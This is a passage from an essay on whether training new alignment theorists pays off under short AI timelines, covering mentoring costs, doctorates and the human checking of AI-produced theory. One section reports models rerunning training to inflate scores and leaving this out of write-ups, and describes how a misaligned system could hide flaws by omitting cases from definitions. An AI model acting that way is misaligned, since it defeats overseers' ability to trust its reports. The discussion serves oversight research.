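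AI could easily reduce the advantage that trained theorists have over beginners. For example, a theorist might need a year for each result, with six months for the proofs and six for definitions and deciding what matters. A beginner might need 18 months for the proofs and six for the rest. If AI did all the proofs instantly, both would take six months. The theorist's output would double and the beginner's would quadruple, so the theorist would no longer gain anything from being better at proofs.

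The theorist's results are still more likely to be worth having. Suppose a third of them are, compared with one in thirty of the beginner's. In this invented example, the theorist goes from being 20 times as productive as the beginner to 10 times as productive once AI does the proofs. Automation makes training in proof technique much less valuable, but a programme that improves judgment can still be worthwhile. If AI then learns to choose definitions as well as the theorist does, the theorist loses that advantage too.

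Nobody has measured $g$ and $h$ for alignment theory. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that shows how someone might. METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a model-training script. People using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two models on a coding task with a clear measure of success. A version for theory would give the same alignment problem to experienced theorists and beginners, with and without AI, and have other theorists judge the results without knowing who wrote them.

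### Theory from a system that may be misaligned

Even if AI systems became better than people at all three tasks, people might not be able to rely on the theory the systems produced. Alignment theory is meant to show whether AI systems are safe, and a misaligned system could have a reason to give a wrong answer. It could do so without writing a false proof, which Lean would reject, by proposing the definition based on $q$, proving two hundred pages of correct theorems about it, and never mentioning copies.

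This can be a problem even if AI systems aren't plotting anything. In the experiment that Owen and Bye describe, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better, and transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 left them out of its own. Both write-ups also made old ideas sound new. Epoch's researchers could discover all this because the models had left a record of their runs and their reasoning. A subtle omission in a definition might leave no such trace. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Bowkis and others that automated researchers are dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets errors through.

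Human theorists also make mistakes and oversell their work, but people still read it. Their mistakes are fairly independent, so one theorist often catches what another has missed. Copies of one AI model are likely to share blind spots, and misaligned copies might also share a motive. Using models from several companies would help, but less so if the companies train them in similar ways.

The objection applies more strongly to some uses of AI than to others. If an untrusted system points out that a copy on a second computer would escape the off button, people can check this in a minute, whatever the system's reason for telling them. They can therefore use AI to find flaws in proposals long before they can trust it to make proposals. But if the system reports that it found no flaw, they can't tell whether the proposal is sound, the system missed a flaw, or it found one and hid it.

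## Whether people trained in theory are needed to direct and check AI

Even after the handoff, people will have to tell AI systems what theory to work on and decide whether to rely on the results. If years of studying theory make someone noticeably better at either job, then premise 4 of the argument against slow training, that a human theorist adds nothing by then, is false.

### Unfinished theory as directions for AI

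In April 2025 Nesov argued that theory needing thirty years of work is worth starting even if AI will take over the research in three, because AI systems could continue it from wherever people leave it. Once AI systems are capable researchers, people will be able to hand them only the research directions that someone has described clearly enough. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory adds to those directions. Without it, people would have to rely more completely on the AI systems' own judgment about what to study.

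Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), because human effort alone is unlikely to make either practical soon. It applies less to research on reading a model's internal workings or on limiting the damage an untrusted model can do, since both might be useful before AI takes over. The argument also applies if only months remain, because people can still use them to make a theory less confused.

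In the off-button problem, someone untrained in theory could only ask AI systems to design a machine that lets people switch it off, and the systems might well settle on the award of 10. Someone who knows about the copper wire and the second computer could ask for a definition that covers every machine carrying on the original system's work, and could attach a list of the proposals that have failed so far. That request would be much closer to what people need, though it wouldn't solve the problem.

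But once someone has written down that request and list, the AI systems need only the document. Nesov's argument is therefore a good reason for existing theorists to write down what they know. It supports training new theorists only if they can add something before the handoff, or if theorists are still needed afterward to choose the next request.

There is some evidence against the argument. Starting from human ideas didn't help Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, though those agents had a benchmark to guide them. In Epoch AI's more open-ended tests, models settled for their first attempts, which suggests their starting point could matter a lot. Nesov's argument is strongest while AI systems are good at developing a theory but bad at choosing one, and nobody knows how long that will last.

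Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, and he also feared that it could do harm. If current work on agent foundations is fundamentally flawed, giving it to AI systems might entrench its mistakes. He suggested giving them less but better guidance, perhaps about research methods or ways to verify results. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since the argument lets theorists continue their existing work.

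A company could give a thousand AI agents the flawed definition based on $q$, and they could spend a month proving theorems about a world with only one machine. Asking the agents to look for flaws in the definition first would reduce this risk. Some theorists may be engaging in motivated reasoning, but that doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The tenfold reduction mostly reflects what else researchers could do with their time, so it bears on premise 5 more than on premise 4.

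### Who would get to direct the AI systems

Jurkovic replied to Nesov that unfinished theory helps only if AI systems take it up. For that to happen, the leaders of an AI company would have to choose the theory or defer to AI systems that chose it. Jurkovic therefore argued that theorists should put much of their effort now into becoming credible and reaching wide agreement about how their research would help. If they fail, Jurkovic warned, all their work will probably have been wasted. Jurkovic allowed that AI systems might see the value of an unpopular theory themselves and persuade the company to devote computing power to it.

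Jurkovic also thought there might be a period when AI agents are very good at carrying out research but not at managing it. Companies would then be eager to hire human experts to supervise many agents. This possibility qualifies the view in Jurkovic's 2024 essay that "AGI can do the rest", and a trained theorist would be most valuable in such a period. But companies would be less likely to hire people who lacked recognisable credentials or good relations with the company. A student halfway through a doctorate has neither, unless a well-known mentor vouches for them.

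John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought Jurkovic was worrying about the wrong people. Wentworth argued that no company had a lasting lead, and that if even one sold access to a leading model, outsiders could direct the research themselves. He advised building the skills needed to use AI researchers productively.

Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS answered that the companies do have an advantage in computing power. Once AI automates research, they may use most of that power themselves, and outsiders won't keep up. Teixeira added that finishing alignment theory sooner doesn't help if someone builds a catastrophic AI first. Wentworth doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research at all.

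Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought companies might stop selling their best models, either because the models had become too useful for cyberattacks or because the companies could earn more by keeping them. If progress accelerated as in *AI 2027*, a 90-day delay could mean a gap like the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released four years apart. Ruthenis hoped a friendly organisation would arrange early access for trusted alignment researchers.

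The startup that later proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture used a model Anthropic had not released. That fits Ruthenis's worry, but it also shows that outsiders can get access if a company wants them to have it. This makes working with a well-connected group more valuable for a student. It also means that someone who trains for five years without learning to direct AI systems would lack half of the skill Wentworth recommends.

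### People who can check the results

In the 2024 discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd described a scenario in which agent foundations would be especially useful. In it, people build AI systems just capable enough to do alignment research, agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, and use the systems to work out how to align it. Existing theory would then help human overseers "ground and evaluate AI output".

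A commenter took this further and said that more people with expertise in agent foundations would help with such oversight. The commenter found this the most persuasive argument for work on agent foundations, but hesitated to bet on it, partly because it's hard to know how much of the remaining work is "tall", meaning it needs conceptual breakthroughs, and how much is "wide", meaning it's a long slog with concepts people already have. It's also unclear how quickly people's ability to oversee research declines as its concepts become more advanced than the ones they know.

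Wide work, which extends existing concepts, is easier to oversee than work that introduces new ones. For example, an AI system might extend a definition of switching off from two machines to a network of ten thousand, with a book-length proof. Lean can check the proof, and a person who understands the definition can judge whether the extended version still means what it should. If the system instead introduces a new concept, and then a dozen more that depend on it, the person has to understand them all before judging the final theorem.

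Suppose a trained theorist has a 90% chance of understanding each new layer of concepts, and a beginner has a 60% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show when training would help most:

| New layers of concepts | Theorist understands them all | Beginner understands them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 66% | 13% |
| 20 | 12% | Almost 0% |

Training makes the biggest difference when a theory has a moderate number of new layers, because a beginner can often follow one new layer, while even a trained theorist usually can't follow twenty.

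Human overseers are also limited by how long it takes to learn new mathematics. In *The Dialectical Theorem*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich estimates that internalising a deep, difficult piece of mathematics for the first time usually takes three to five years of hard work. If AI systems introduced a concept that deep every month, overseers would fall behind almost at once. They could ask the systems for better explanations, but a misaligned system could omit the second computer from its explanation as easily as from its definition. A moratorium would help only if people also made the AI systems wait until the overseers caught up.

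Thomas Koberda, Kontorovich's partner in that dialogue, makes the general case for expert checkers in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. He argues that almost anyone can get an AI system to produce a subtly wrong argument, but finding the error may take years of training. He also argues that judgment can't be learned as a managerial skill without the mathematics, because a person who hasn't mastered much of a subject can't reliably tell whether a suggestion deserves trust.

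#### What a period of checking adds to the sum

The basic formula for the break-even multiplier ignores any work after the handoff. Suppose trained people remain useful for $w$ years after it and untrained people don't. If a year of checking is worth as much to a trained person as a year of research, and $w$ is no longer than the training, the multiplier becomes

$$k = 2^{(T-w)/M},$$

where $T$ is the length of the training and $M$ is the median number of years until the handoff. A checking period thus has the same effect as shortening the training by $w$ years. With a median of one year and a training of five, one year of checking reduces the multiplier from 32 to 16, and two years reduce it to 8.

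A year of checking could matter far more than an ordinary year. During a moratorium, AI systems might produce decades' worth of theory in months, and the few people able to judge it might decide whether a company goes ahead. If that year counts ten times as much, the multiplier in the example falls to about 2.9, which a good theorist might well reach. But the student has only a one-in-sixteen chance of qualifying before the checking period ends, so the result depends on a very large benefit in an unlikely case. The calculation also assumes that a student four years into training is useless, which is surely wrong.

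### What a student could contribute after a year or two

Both arguments favour people who already have good judgment when the handoff comes. In the earlier example with a 70% chance of a fast case and a 30% chance of a slow one, a student starting a five-year training today has these chances, if the milestone is the handoff:

| When the handoff comes | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| First year of training | 36% |
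| Second year | 19% |
| Third to fifth year | 19% |
| After the training ends | 26% |

The student is therefore more likely than not to have had less than two years of training. With that little training, a good student can prove modest results on problems a mentor has chosen, but probably can't choose the problems, so they would have little to add to the AI systems' choice of research direction.

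Students could still write down what their mentors know. An AI system can probably summarise published papers better than a first-year student, but it can't read a theorist's unpublished reasons for abandoning an idea. A student who asks about every failed approach to the off-button problem, and records why each one failed, produces the kind of document that Nesov's argument calls for. This takes months rather than years, and a good assistant with no plans to become a theorist could do some of it.

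Checking is harder. Suppose 30% of the AI systems' proposals contain a hidden flaw, and human checkers never reject a sound one. If a theorist spots 80% of the flaws, about 8% of the proposals they approve will be flawed. If a beginner spots only 20%, the figure is about 26%, barely lower than the 30% with no check. A beginner's approval could do harm if a company treated it as a serious safeguard.

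A second-year student working alone who spots half the flaws would reduce the chance to 18%. If the student and the theorist missed flaws independently, together they would reduce it to 4%, half the level the theorist reaches alone. The real gain would be smaller, because the student learned what to look for from the theorist and probably shares some blind spots. These rates are invented too, but partial training could be useful in a team even if it is inadequate for someone working alone.

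#### What AI safety organisations reported

MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees said that senior engineers were far more effective with AI tools than junior ones. Senior engineers noticed and corrected bad design in AI-written code, while juniors often accepted the code uncritically and someone had to rewrite it later. This is evidence that existing skill helps people check AI, but it concerns software engineers, who usually discover a program's faults when they try to extend it. Theorists may not discover a bad definition by trying to build on it.

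Most of the technical organisations expected conceptual "Connectors" to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. They still mostly wanted people to carry out experiments, but expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. MATS considers research taste, or judgment, perhaps the most essential skill to develop and the most elusive.

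These are impressions from a small number of conversations, and MATS says it didn't attempt a quantitative study. One reader of the findings pointed out that organisations can expect to value Connectors without creating jobs for them. MATS replied that it had not formally checked how its 2024 findings held up, but thought they had been right about the general direction. The forecast predates the AI advances of 2026, which could have made conceptual researchers more valuable or brought forward the date when AI replaces them.

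The interviews are less encouraging for students than for established theorists. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations preferred to hire people who needed little supervision. Some said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone could work independently or only did well under close guidance. Someone one year into training is still a junior by these standards, and a senior theorist would have to divide their limited time between that person and AI systems.

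### If AI could solve every problem in mathematics

Mathematicians have spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to keep training people. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts covering nearly 400 families of problems. Some doctoral students were already hearing that "math is solved" and that they should leave. In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich ask whether, in the worst case, anyone would still need training.

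Koberda and Kontorovich start by granting a "Solved Axiom", that AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI can solve together. They have chess in mind, where human players used to team up with computers. Computers soon became so strong that a team usually lost if its human overruled the machine. Koberda and Kontorovich extend the axiom to explaining mathematics, choosing the next questions and running a research programme. Neither thinks it describes today's AI. They then consider the "Training Premise", that if the axiom holds, nobody will want mathematical training any more.

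Kontorovich argues that the Training Premise is false even so, because some people will keep wanting to learn mathematics, their teachers will have to be experts, and those experts will need training. In Kontorovich's view, people who can think deeply and at length have richer lives, and pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think like that. Kontorovich also expects that most people who want to learn it will want to learn from other people, citing the unpopularity of video lessons during the pandemic and the failure of mass online courses. Kontorovich thinks this would hold even if all outside funding for research disappeared, because students would still pay to learn.

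Koberda is less sure, because an AI system that fits the axiom might be better company than any human teacher, and there may be more pleasant ways to live a rich life than spending years frustrated by hard problems. Koberda therefore wants to add another axiom that people must understand important subjects well enough to evaluate what AI produces.

Kontorovich's argument is about what people will want to study, so it applies only weakly to alignment. Someone might enjoy alignment theory and find that it sharpens their thinking, but their enjoyment doesn't make AI systems safer. The dialogue also begins by setting aside the possibility that humans won't exist, because it would make the question moot, but many alignment theorists took up the subject to prevent that outcome.

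Koberda's axiom matters more in alignment than in most of mathematics. In chess, everyone can see who won, so a player can defer to the computer without asking what it is trying to do. The Solved Axiom concerns only what AI can do. A system able to solve alignment might still give people something other than a solution, and they would have to decide whether to believe it. The Solved Axiom could therefore be true and the Training Premise false for alignment theory, because people would still need to judge the answers even if they could no longer help find them.

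*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) recounts that two organisations responsible for Lean and its library examined the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release and certified that it proved the standard statement. Alignment theory has no standard statement to compare a formal proof with, so someone would have to judge the definitions. If the work is wide, those definitions might fill only a few pages even when the proof runs to millions of lines, and a handful of well-trained readers might be enough to judge them.

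#### Reasons that rest on valuing human understanding

Hadari and Koberda also consider a more extreme future, in which the frontier of mathematics is permanently beyond human understanding, perhaps even with a superintelligent AI to explain it. For this case they drop the claim that human mathematicians are indispensable and argue instead that intellectual life is part of human flourishing, that communities should be able to govern what they depend on, and above all that each generation owes the next the chance to develop its own understanding.

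In that future, human checking of alignment theory has failed. Hadari and Koberda's values could still justify teaching the subject, since a community that depends entirely on systems it can't question or replace has lost some of its freedom, however reliable the systems are. But someone who trains theorists for this reason shouldn't expect them to catch errors. Hadari and Koberda also make the more practical point that people acquire expertise through something like an apprenticeship, and if the tradition dies out, nobody can assume that AI would restore it. That supports keeping some theorists as what Etingof and Gerovitch call an "intellectual reserve", which alignment might need if AI progress stalled or governments paused it.

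Other mathematicians see human understanding as the whole purpose of mathematics. Madore (2026), in *Letter to a worried student*, says that AI solutions serve no purpose unless some humans understand them, and Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, calls mathematics a human practice by definition. Whatever its merits for mathematics, this view doesn't fit alignment. If a theorem leads a company to build an AI system that people can reliably switch off, everyone benefits, including people who can't follow the proof. Human understanding matters to alignment mainly because it helps people find out whether the theorem is the right one.

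Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics, and says human mathematicians will then be needed more than ever, "if we value human understanding". Universities might be tempted to reward building theories and asking questions, since AI systems are arguably still weaker than people at both. Litt thinks this would be unwise because models improve much faster than universities adapt, a warning that applies directly to alignment. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) likewise predicts that anyone who hopes AI is inherently unable to pose problems or build theories will be disappointed.

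Training someone for five years because today's AI is bad at definitions is the kind of bet Litt advises against. The argument that people are needed to check AI is safer, since they may need to judge a system's work even when the system outperforms them at every task. Litt adds that if models remain weak in some area, mathematicians can adjust later. Alignment theory has less room to adjust later, because new theorists take years to train and the need for them could arise within months.

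### A student who is leaving mathematics

An anonymous doctoral student explains in *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, why they will leave academia after their degree. They love spending months on a lemma, failing, and slowly seeing why the answer had to be what it is. They think the profession is turning into one that interprets and organises results produced by machines, which they never wanted to do. They aren't leaving because of job security or because AI can do better mathematics than they ever could.

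That is a good reason for this student to leave, but a weak one for someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI. Directing and checking AI systems may be dull and still be the most useful work a theorist can do. Dullness affects recruitment, though, because people who love solving problems may not want a job reading AI-written definitions and looking for what they leave out.

The student's other complaint applies fully to training overseers for alignment research. Established mathematicians can use AI well because they have intuition and taste, which they probably gained from years of struggling with hard problems. The student asks how anyone new will learn to recognise a promising idea if AI now does that work. Koberda's essay proposes alternating between training without AI and training with it. Alignment students could do the same, but training without AI is slow, and they may not have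 much time.

Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, urged the student to stay and help change the field. In *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), he repeats an earlier warning that mathematics is about to lose "an entire generation of mathematicians". His argument depends on newcomers having a long time to shape the field. A student who expects the handoff in two years can't count on having that long in alignment theory.

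The fear of losing a generation has some support. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9% of the graduate students and postdocs who answered the question said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them replied before OpenAI's October release. One respondent was considering moving into AI safety if they became worried enough about existential risk and believed they could make a difference. Mathematicians like this one already have the technical skill that Koberda considers essential to judgment, and many have seen their own research ideas fail. If they need only one or two years to retrain, they could be ready to check AI systems' work well before an undergraduate who starts a doctorate today.

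## What students and mentors could do instead

Premise 5 of the argument against slow training is that student and mentor have better uses for those years. For the student, this depends on which other jobs they could get. MATS accepted only 15% of 429 applicants to the programme described in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. Even among those accepted, 24% said they would otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor, 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% said they would have taken classes. A student who turns down a doctorate hoping to join an alignment team may end up in a job unrelated to alignment.

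Getting a job at an AI safety organisation may also contribute less to safety than it seems to. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that the organisation would otherwise hire another applicant who cares about safety, whereas a doctoral place might go to someone with no interest in it.

### What the student gives up

Experimental alignment work gives the quickest results. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in it, and over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. The next round starts in January 2027. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), applicants need strong Python skills but no doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* advertises a 12-week programme whose typical scholar publishes at least one paper at a top machine learning venue. The programme is in interpretability,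 the study of what happens inside neural networks.

Dovetail's first fellows wrote no papers in three months, and its organiser thinks experimental projects have a built-in advantage. A newcomer can form a hypothesis, train a small model and often write a coherent paper even if the result surprises them. A theorist whose definition fails usually has much less to publish. But papers are a poor measure of usefulness, and these programmes select people who might have published anyway.

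If AI timelines turn out to be long, a beginner's skill at running experiments may not stay valuable for long, since AI is already taking over routine experiments. Someone who has also learned to choose experiments would be in a better position.

Engineering is a quick alternative only for people who are already engineers. In its 2025 interviews, MATS found that leading AI companies mostly use their existing engineers to build safety methods into products. This work requires skills that people usually develop over years in industry, so for a mathematics graduate, learning them would be another form of slow training. The ability to recognise a badly designed system would probably stay useful longest, since AI agents already write whole features.

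Policy work can also start quickly for someone with the right background. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* is by someone trained in law who received an offer in December for a programme starting in February and planned to study AI companies' liability for harm. One commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* thinks people overestimate how long it takes to become an expert on a narrow topic such as the governance of computing power. But MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, and that people learn much of this only through mentors and internships. That knowledge should still be useful if AI comes late, though a talented mathematician may have no particular gift for policy work.

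Training in theory is least useful in its first year or two, but the mathematics goes out of date slowly, and research judgment should stay useful for as long as people have to decide what to study or believe. A student who chooses this training therefore gives up the most if advanced AI arrives early, and may give up very little if it arrives late.

### What the mentor gives up

MATS's *Summer 2026* lists mentoring hours for two theoretical groups. Each week, the agent foundations mentor by default meets each scholar for an hour and holds a two-hour group meeting. At the Alignment Research Center, scholars get at least an hour a week, and two or three is not uncommon. The interpretability mentor spends an hour and a half a week with each pair. With three scholars, the agent foundations mentor would spend 20 hours per scholar over 12 weeks, compared with nine for the interpretability mentor.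 Neither total includes reading drafts or answering messages.

Most of this time comes out of research. Rocket and colleagues found that for 95% of mentors, taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects. Fewer mentors than expected said that mentoring had advanced their own research agenda. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist, benefited more than most, because an earlier round led to someone being hired to work on her agenda. Several mentors mainly gained mentoring experience, which is less useful if they have only a year or two left to use it.

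A mentor who spends three hours a week on one student, 46 weeks a year, spends 690 hours over five years, or about four months of full-time work. The survey's answers imply that mentors valued a productive hour at about $690 and scholars valued one at about $160. On those very rough figures, three hours of the mentor's time cost as much as 13 of the student's, so supervision adds about a third to the cost of a student's 40-hour week.

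The student may make up for the mentor's time by becoming a theorist. Suppose AI has the same chance of taking over theory each year, with a median of two years until it does. The mentor can then expect to give up about nine weeks of research, and the student can expect to do about 27 weeks of useful work after the training. This makes up for the mentor's time if the student becomes at least a third as productive as the mentor. With a median of one year, the mentor gives up about five weeks and the student gets about two, so the student would have to become more than twice as productive as the mentor.

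These sums leave out the student's time, even though training takes more of the student's time than the mentor's. They also assume that all of a mentor's hours are equally valuable. Researchers often say they can manage only two to five hours of hard thinking a day. Three hours of supervision a week might take 15% of the mentor's best time if it uses those hours, but very little if it replaces email.

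Many researchers seem willing to mentor for a few months. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS heard from 87 prospective mentors, who together asked for 223 scholars, more than it could support. That doesn't show they would supervise someone for five years, particularly now that they could spend the same hours directing AI systems. Spending less time on each student could make the mentoring less useful, since MATS alumni generally got less from mentors who had very limited time or little experience.

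### The dispute over doctorates

Adam Gleave claims that a doctorate is usually the best training for research leads, the people who decide what to investigate and how to respond to the results. But he doesn't think most people in AI safety should do one. Someone who wants to become very good at running experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team.

The alternatives to a doctorate give less practice at this. Companies often set research directions from above, and research assistants mostly carry out a professor's ideas. Independent researchers choose their own problems but may struggle to find a mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. A doctorate typically offers three to five years of funding, enough time to try two or more ambitious research agendas. It also gives students a supervisor who benefits from their success.

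*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes a less attractive version of the degree, in which the student works alone for months and meets once a week with someone who may not know the topic. Academics far from AI companies can invent a problem, convince themselves that it matters and spend years on it. A critic of Gleave's essay wrote that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that almost any other job is better preparation than working under an advisor who isn't producing clear, honest research. Gleave replied that even an ordinary doctorate teaches useful habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline and repeating an experiment before trusting the result.

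Much of this dispute is about machine learning, and several of the arguments on both sides apply less to theorists, who have few experiments to repeat, don't need much computing power and rarely expect a company to adopt a theorem straight away. A more important point, which Gleave concedes, is that a doctorate by default does very little to teach students how to tell whether a result matters for safety. They are likely to learn this only if people around them care about alignment.

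Most of an alignment theorist's job is working out which questions to ask. Someone who spends five years on an unrelated branch of mathematics will get much better at proving theorems, which AI already does extremely well, but may still never think to ask about the copper wire in the off-button problem. The case for a doctorate is therefore rather weak unless the supervisor works on alignment.

### Leaving early

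*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, says that students can leave a PhD if the work goes badly or a better opportunity comes up. It warns that leaving may upset the advisor and harm the AI safety community, presumably because professors might become less willing to accept similar students. A student who leaves may also lose a visa, and gives up the degree, which matters for becoming a professor and helps in government.

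*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says many students stay too long because quitting feels like failure. Its writer had promised before starting to reconsider later, and left after becoming unhappy and unproductive and losing faith in the work's impact. If students and supervisors agreed at the outset on a date to reconsider, the decision to leave would be easier and would surprise the supervisor less.

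In the discussion of *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen noted that dropping out of a doctorate is easier than dropping into one, which favours starting. But he added that if people find out only when AGI arrives that timelines were short, it's too late to switch, whereas people who learn that timelines are long still have time to act on it.

Yearly reviews won't necessarily make students leave, either. In the earlier example, the chance of the slow case rises from 30% to 45% if a year passes without the handoff, and it keeps rising after that. The student also has less training left each year. Without other news, a student who was right to start therefore has a stronger reason to continue every year. The reviews mainly help students act on other news, such as a new AI system that judges definitions well or signs that the student doesn't judge them well.

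Applying to a PhD is a much smaller commitment than starting one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks, with fees of around $80 per application. Many American deadlines fall in mid-December. Someone who applies now can wait until September 2027 to decide, when it should be clearer whether the most aggressive forecasts for that year were right. Missing the deadline usually means waiting until September 2028 to begin.

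### Training in stages

A programme can also build these decisions into its design. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* describes the first ten weeks as an extended work trial. Fellows meet the organisers two to five times a week and must write something up at the end, even if they have no results.

MATS (2026) has a similar structure, with 12 weeks of research followed by an extension of 6 to 12 months for about 75% of fellows. Reviewers assess the fellows' milestones without knowing whose work they are reading, and mentors also have to endorse them. MATS reports that in its four-month extension in 2024, 75% of scholars published results in some form, including blog posts and code.

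Early deadlines could easily harm a theorist's training. A student who has to show a result every three months will tend to choose small extensions of known theorems, which AI can now produce quickly. A mentor would do better to ask for a record of failed proposals, because writing the record is good practice in finding flaws. At the yearly review, the mentor could ask whether the student had found any flaws the mentor had missed.

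### Retraining experienced academics

A researcher from another field may need only one or two years of retraining. According to MATS, Adam Shai earned a doctorate at Caltech and spent over a decade studying the brain, most recently at Stanford, before turning to AI safety. Filan (2024), in *36*, interviewed him and Paul Riechers, his co-founder at the research organisation Simplex. They apply computational mechanics, a branch of physics about predicting random processes, to neural networks. Shai has since become a MATS mentor, so his retraining also made more supervision available.

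In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd names Shai's work as a highlight of the programme's record with experienced academics. Nora Ammann, who helped found PIBBSS, also considers it a great example but notes that his ideas were already relatively mature when the programme supported them. His work is a single, selected success that combines theory with the study of existing networks, so it doesn't show how often a neuroscientist could learn to do alignment theory without experiments.

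Mentors are also scarce for experienced mathematicians who want to retrain. Dovetail's organiser turned down some applicants because their mathematics or career stage was too advanced for the organiser to help them. Experienced mathematicians probably need regular arguments with an alignment theorist more than they need lessons. They may also be leaving a secure post, and so giving up more than a student would, even though their training is shorter.

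### Two choices and three arrival dates

An invented example can illustrate what a student risks with each choice. A newcomer to an experimental team produces one unit of work a year for five years and 1.5 a year after that. A theory trainee produces nothing in the first year, half a unit in each of the next four, and three units a year once trained. Supervision takes three hours a week.

| When AI takes over their work | Slow training | Immediate work |
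| --- | --- | --- |
| End of year 1 | 0 units. The mentor has lost about 140 hours. | 1 unit, perhaps a paper about current systems. |
| End of year 3 | 1 unit, and someone who could help a senior theorist check AI's work. | 3 units, but little training in theory. |
| After year 10 | 17 units in the first ten years, 15 of them after the training. | 12.5 units in the first ten years, and one theorist fewer. |

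Slow training loses one unit in the first case and two in the second, and gains at least 4.5 in the third. If the first two cases are equally likely, slow training is the better choice when the chance of the third is above 25%. If each unit matters ten times as much when AI arrives early, that threshold rises to 77%. The weight a student gives to early work can therefore matter more than any plausible disagreement about the other numbers.

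Charbel-Raphaël's guess that short timelines make this research ten times less useful changes the result much less. Applying this discount to the trainee's output in the first two cases raises the threshold only from 25% to 30%, because the trainee would have produced so little by then.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* proposes a similar exercise. Readers write down their probabilities for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date, and estimate each plan's impact. They then choose the plan with the highest impact weighted by the probability of its date. This is a good way to notice that a plan depends on one date, but it leaves out how well each plan would do on the other dates. At a 25% chance of late arrival, the two choices in the table are equally good, but the exercise would give slow training 4.25 units and immediate work only 1.5, because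 it omits the 12.5 units that immediate work would produce if AI came late. Scoring every plan against every date would correct this.

### One student's choice and the field's

If every applicant used the same table and forecast, they would all make the same choice. But each of the first few theorists adds more value than the hundredth, so applicants shouldn't all take the same path. Suppose the value of a group of theorists grows with the square root of its size. Ten theorists would then provide half the value of forty at a quarter of the cost. A funder could sensibly pay for those ten while advising most applicants to do something else.

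One commenter on Lawsen's essay imagined a community that thinks AI is equally likely to arrive within ten years, on a medium timescale or later. Because an extra person may matter more if AI comes soon, the commenter suggested that the best division of effort might be something like 70%, 15% and 15%, which would still leave some effort for preparing for a late arrival. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether work aimed at short timelines has more effect.

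Lawsen doubted that it usually makes sense to start by deciding what fraction of a community should do what. That is reasonable for careers in general, but alignment theory is small enough that a few funders and mentors can largely determine how many people work on what. MATS already chooses mentors partly to build a varied collection of "research bets". In the winter programme that Rocket and colleagues describe, about 8% of the 63 scholars (roughly five people) worked on agent foundations.

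Advice that a few people should train and most should not is hard to follow, because each applicant has to know which group they belong to. Almost everyone who loves mathematics has a motive to think they are one of the few. Experience doesn't necessarily settle the question. After three years of research and a successful grant application, Dovetail's organiser was still "very unclear" about their own skill in mathematics research. They had also seen other people repeatedly win funding that the organiser thought they didn't use well.

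A trial with a mentor would give better evidence, but one trial isn't enough. Suppose one applicant in twenty should train slowly, and 80% of those people pass a three-month trial, along with 10% of the rest. Only about 30% of those who pass will be people who should train slowly. If they then did a second trial with a different theorist, who was equally accurate but made unrelated mistakes, the figure would be 77% among those who passed both. This is a good argument for staged training, since even people who belong in the programme can't be sure of it at the start.

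But trials for a hundred applicants, at an hour a week for 12 weeks, would take 1,200 hours of mentors' time, so mentors need a quicker way to shorten the list. The mentor in agent foundations says that an applicant's fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Mentors could test both in an afternoon by having applicants find hidden flaws in a few off-button proposals without help from AI.
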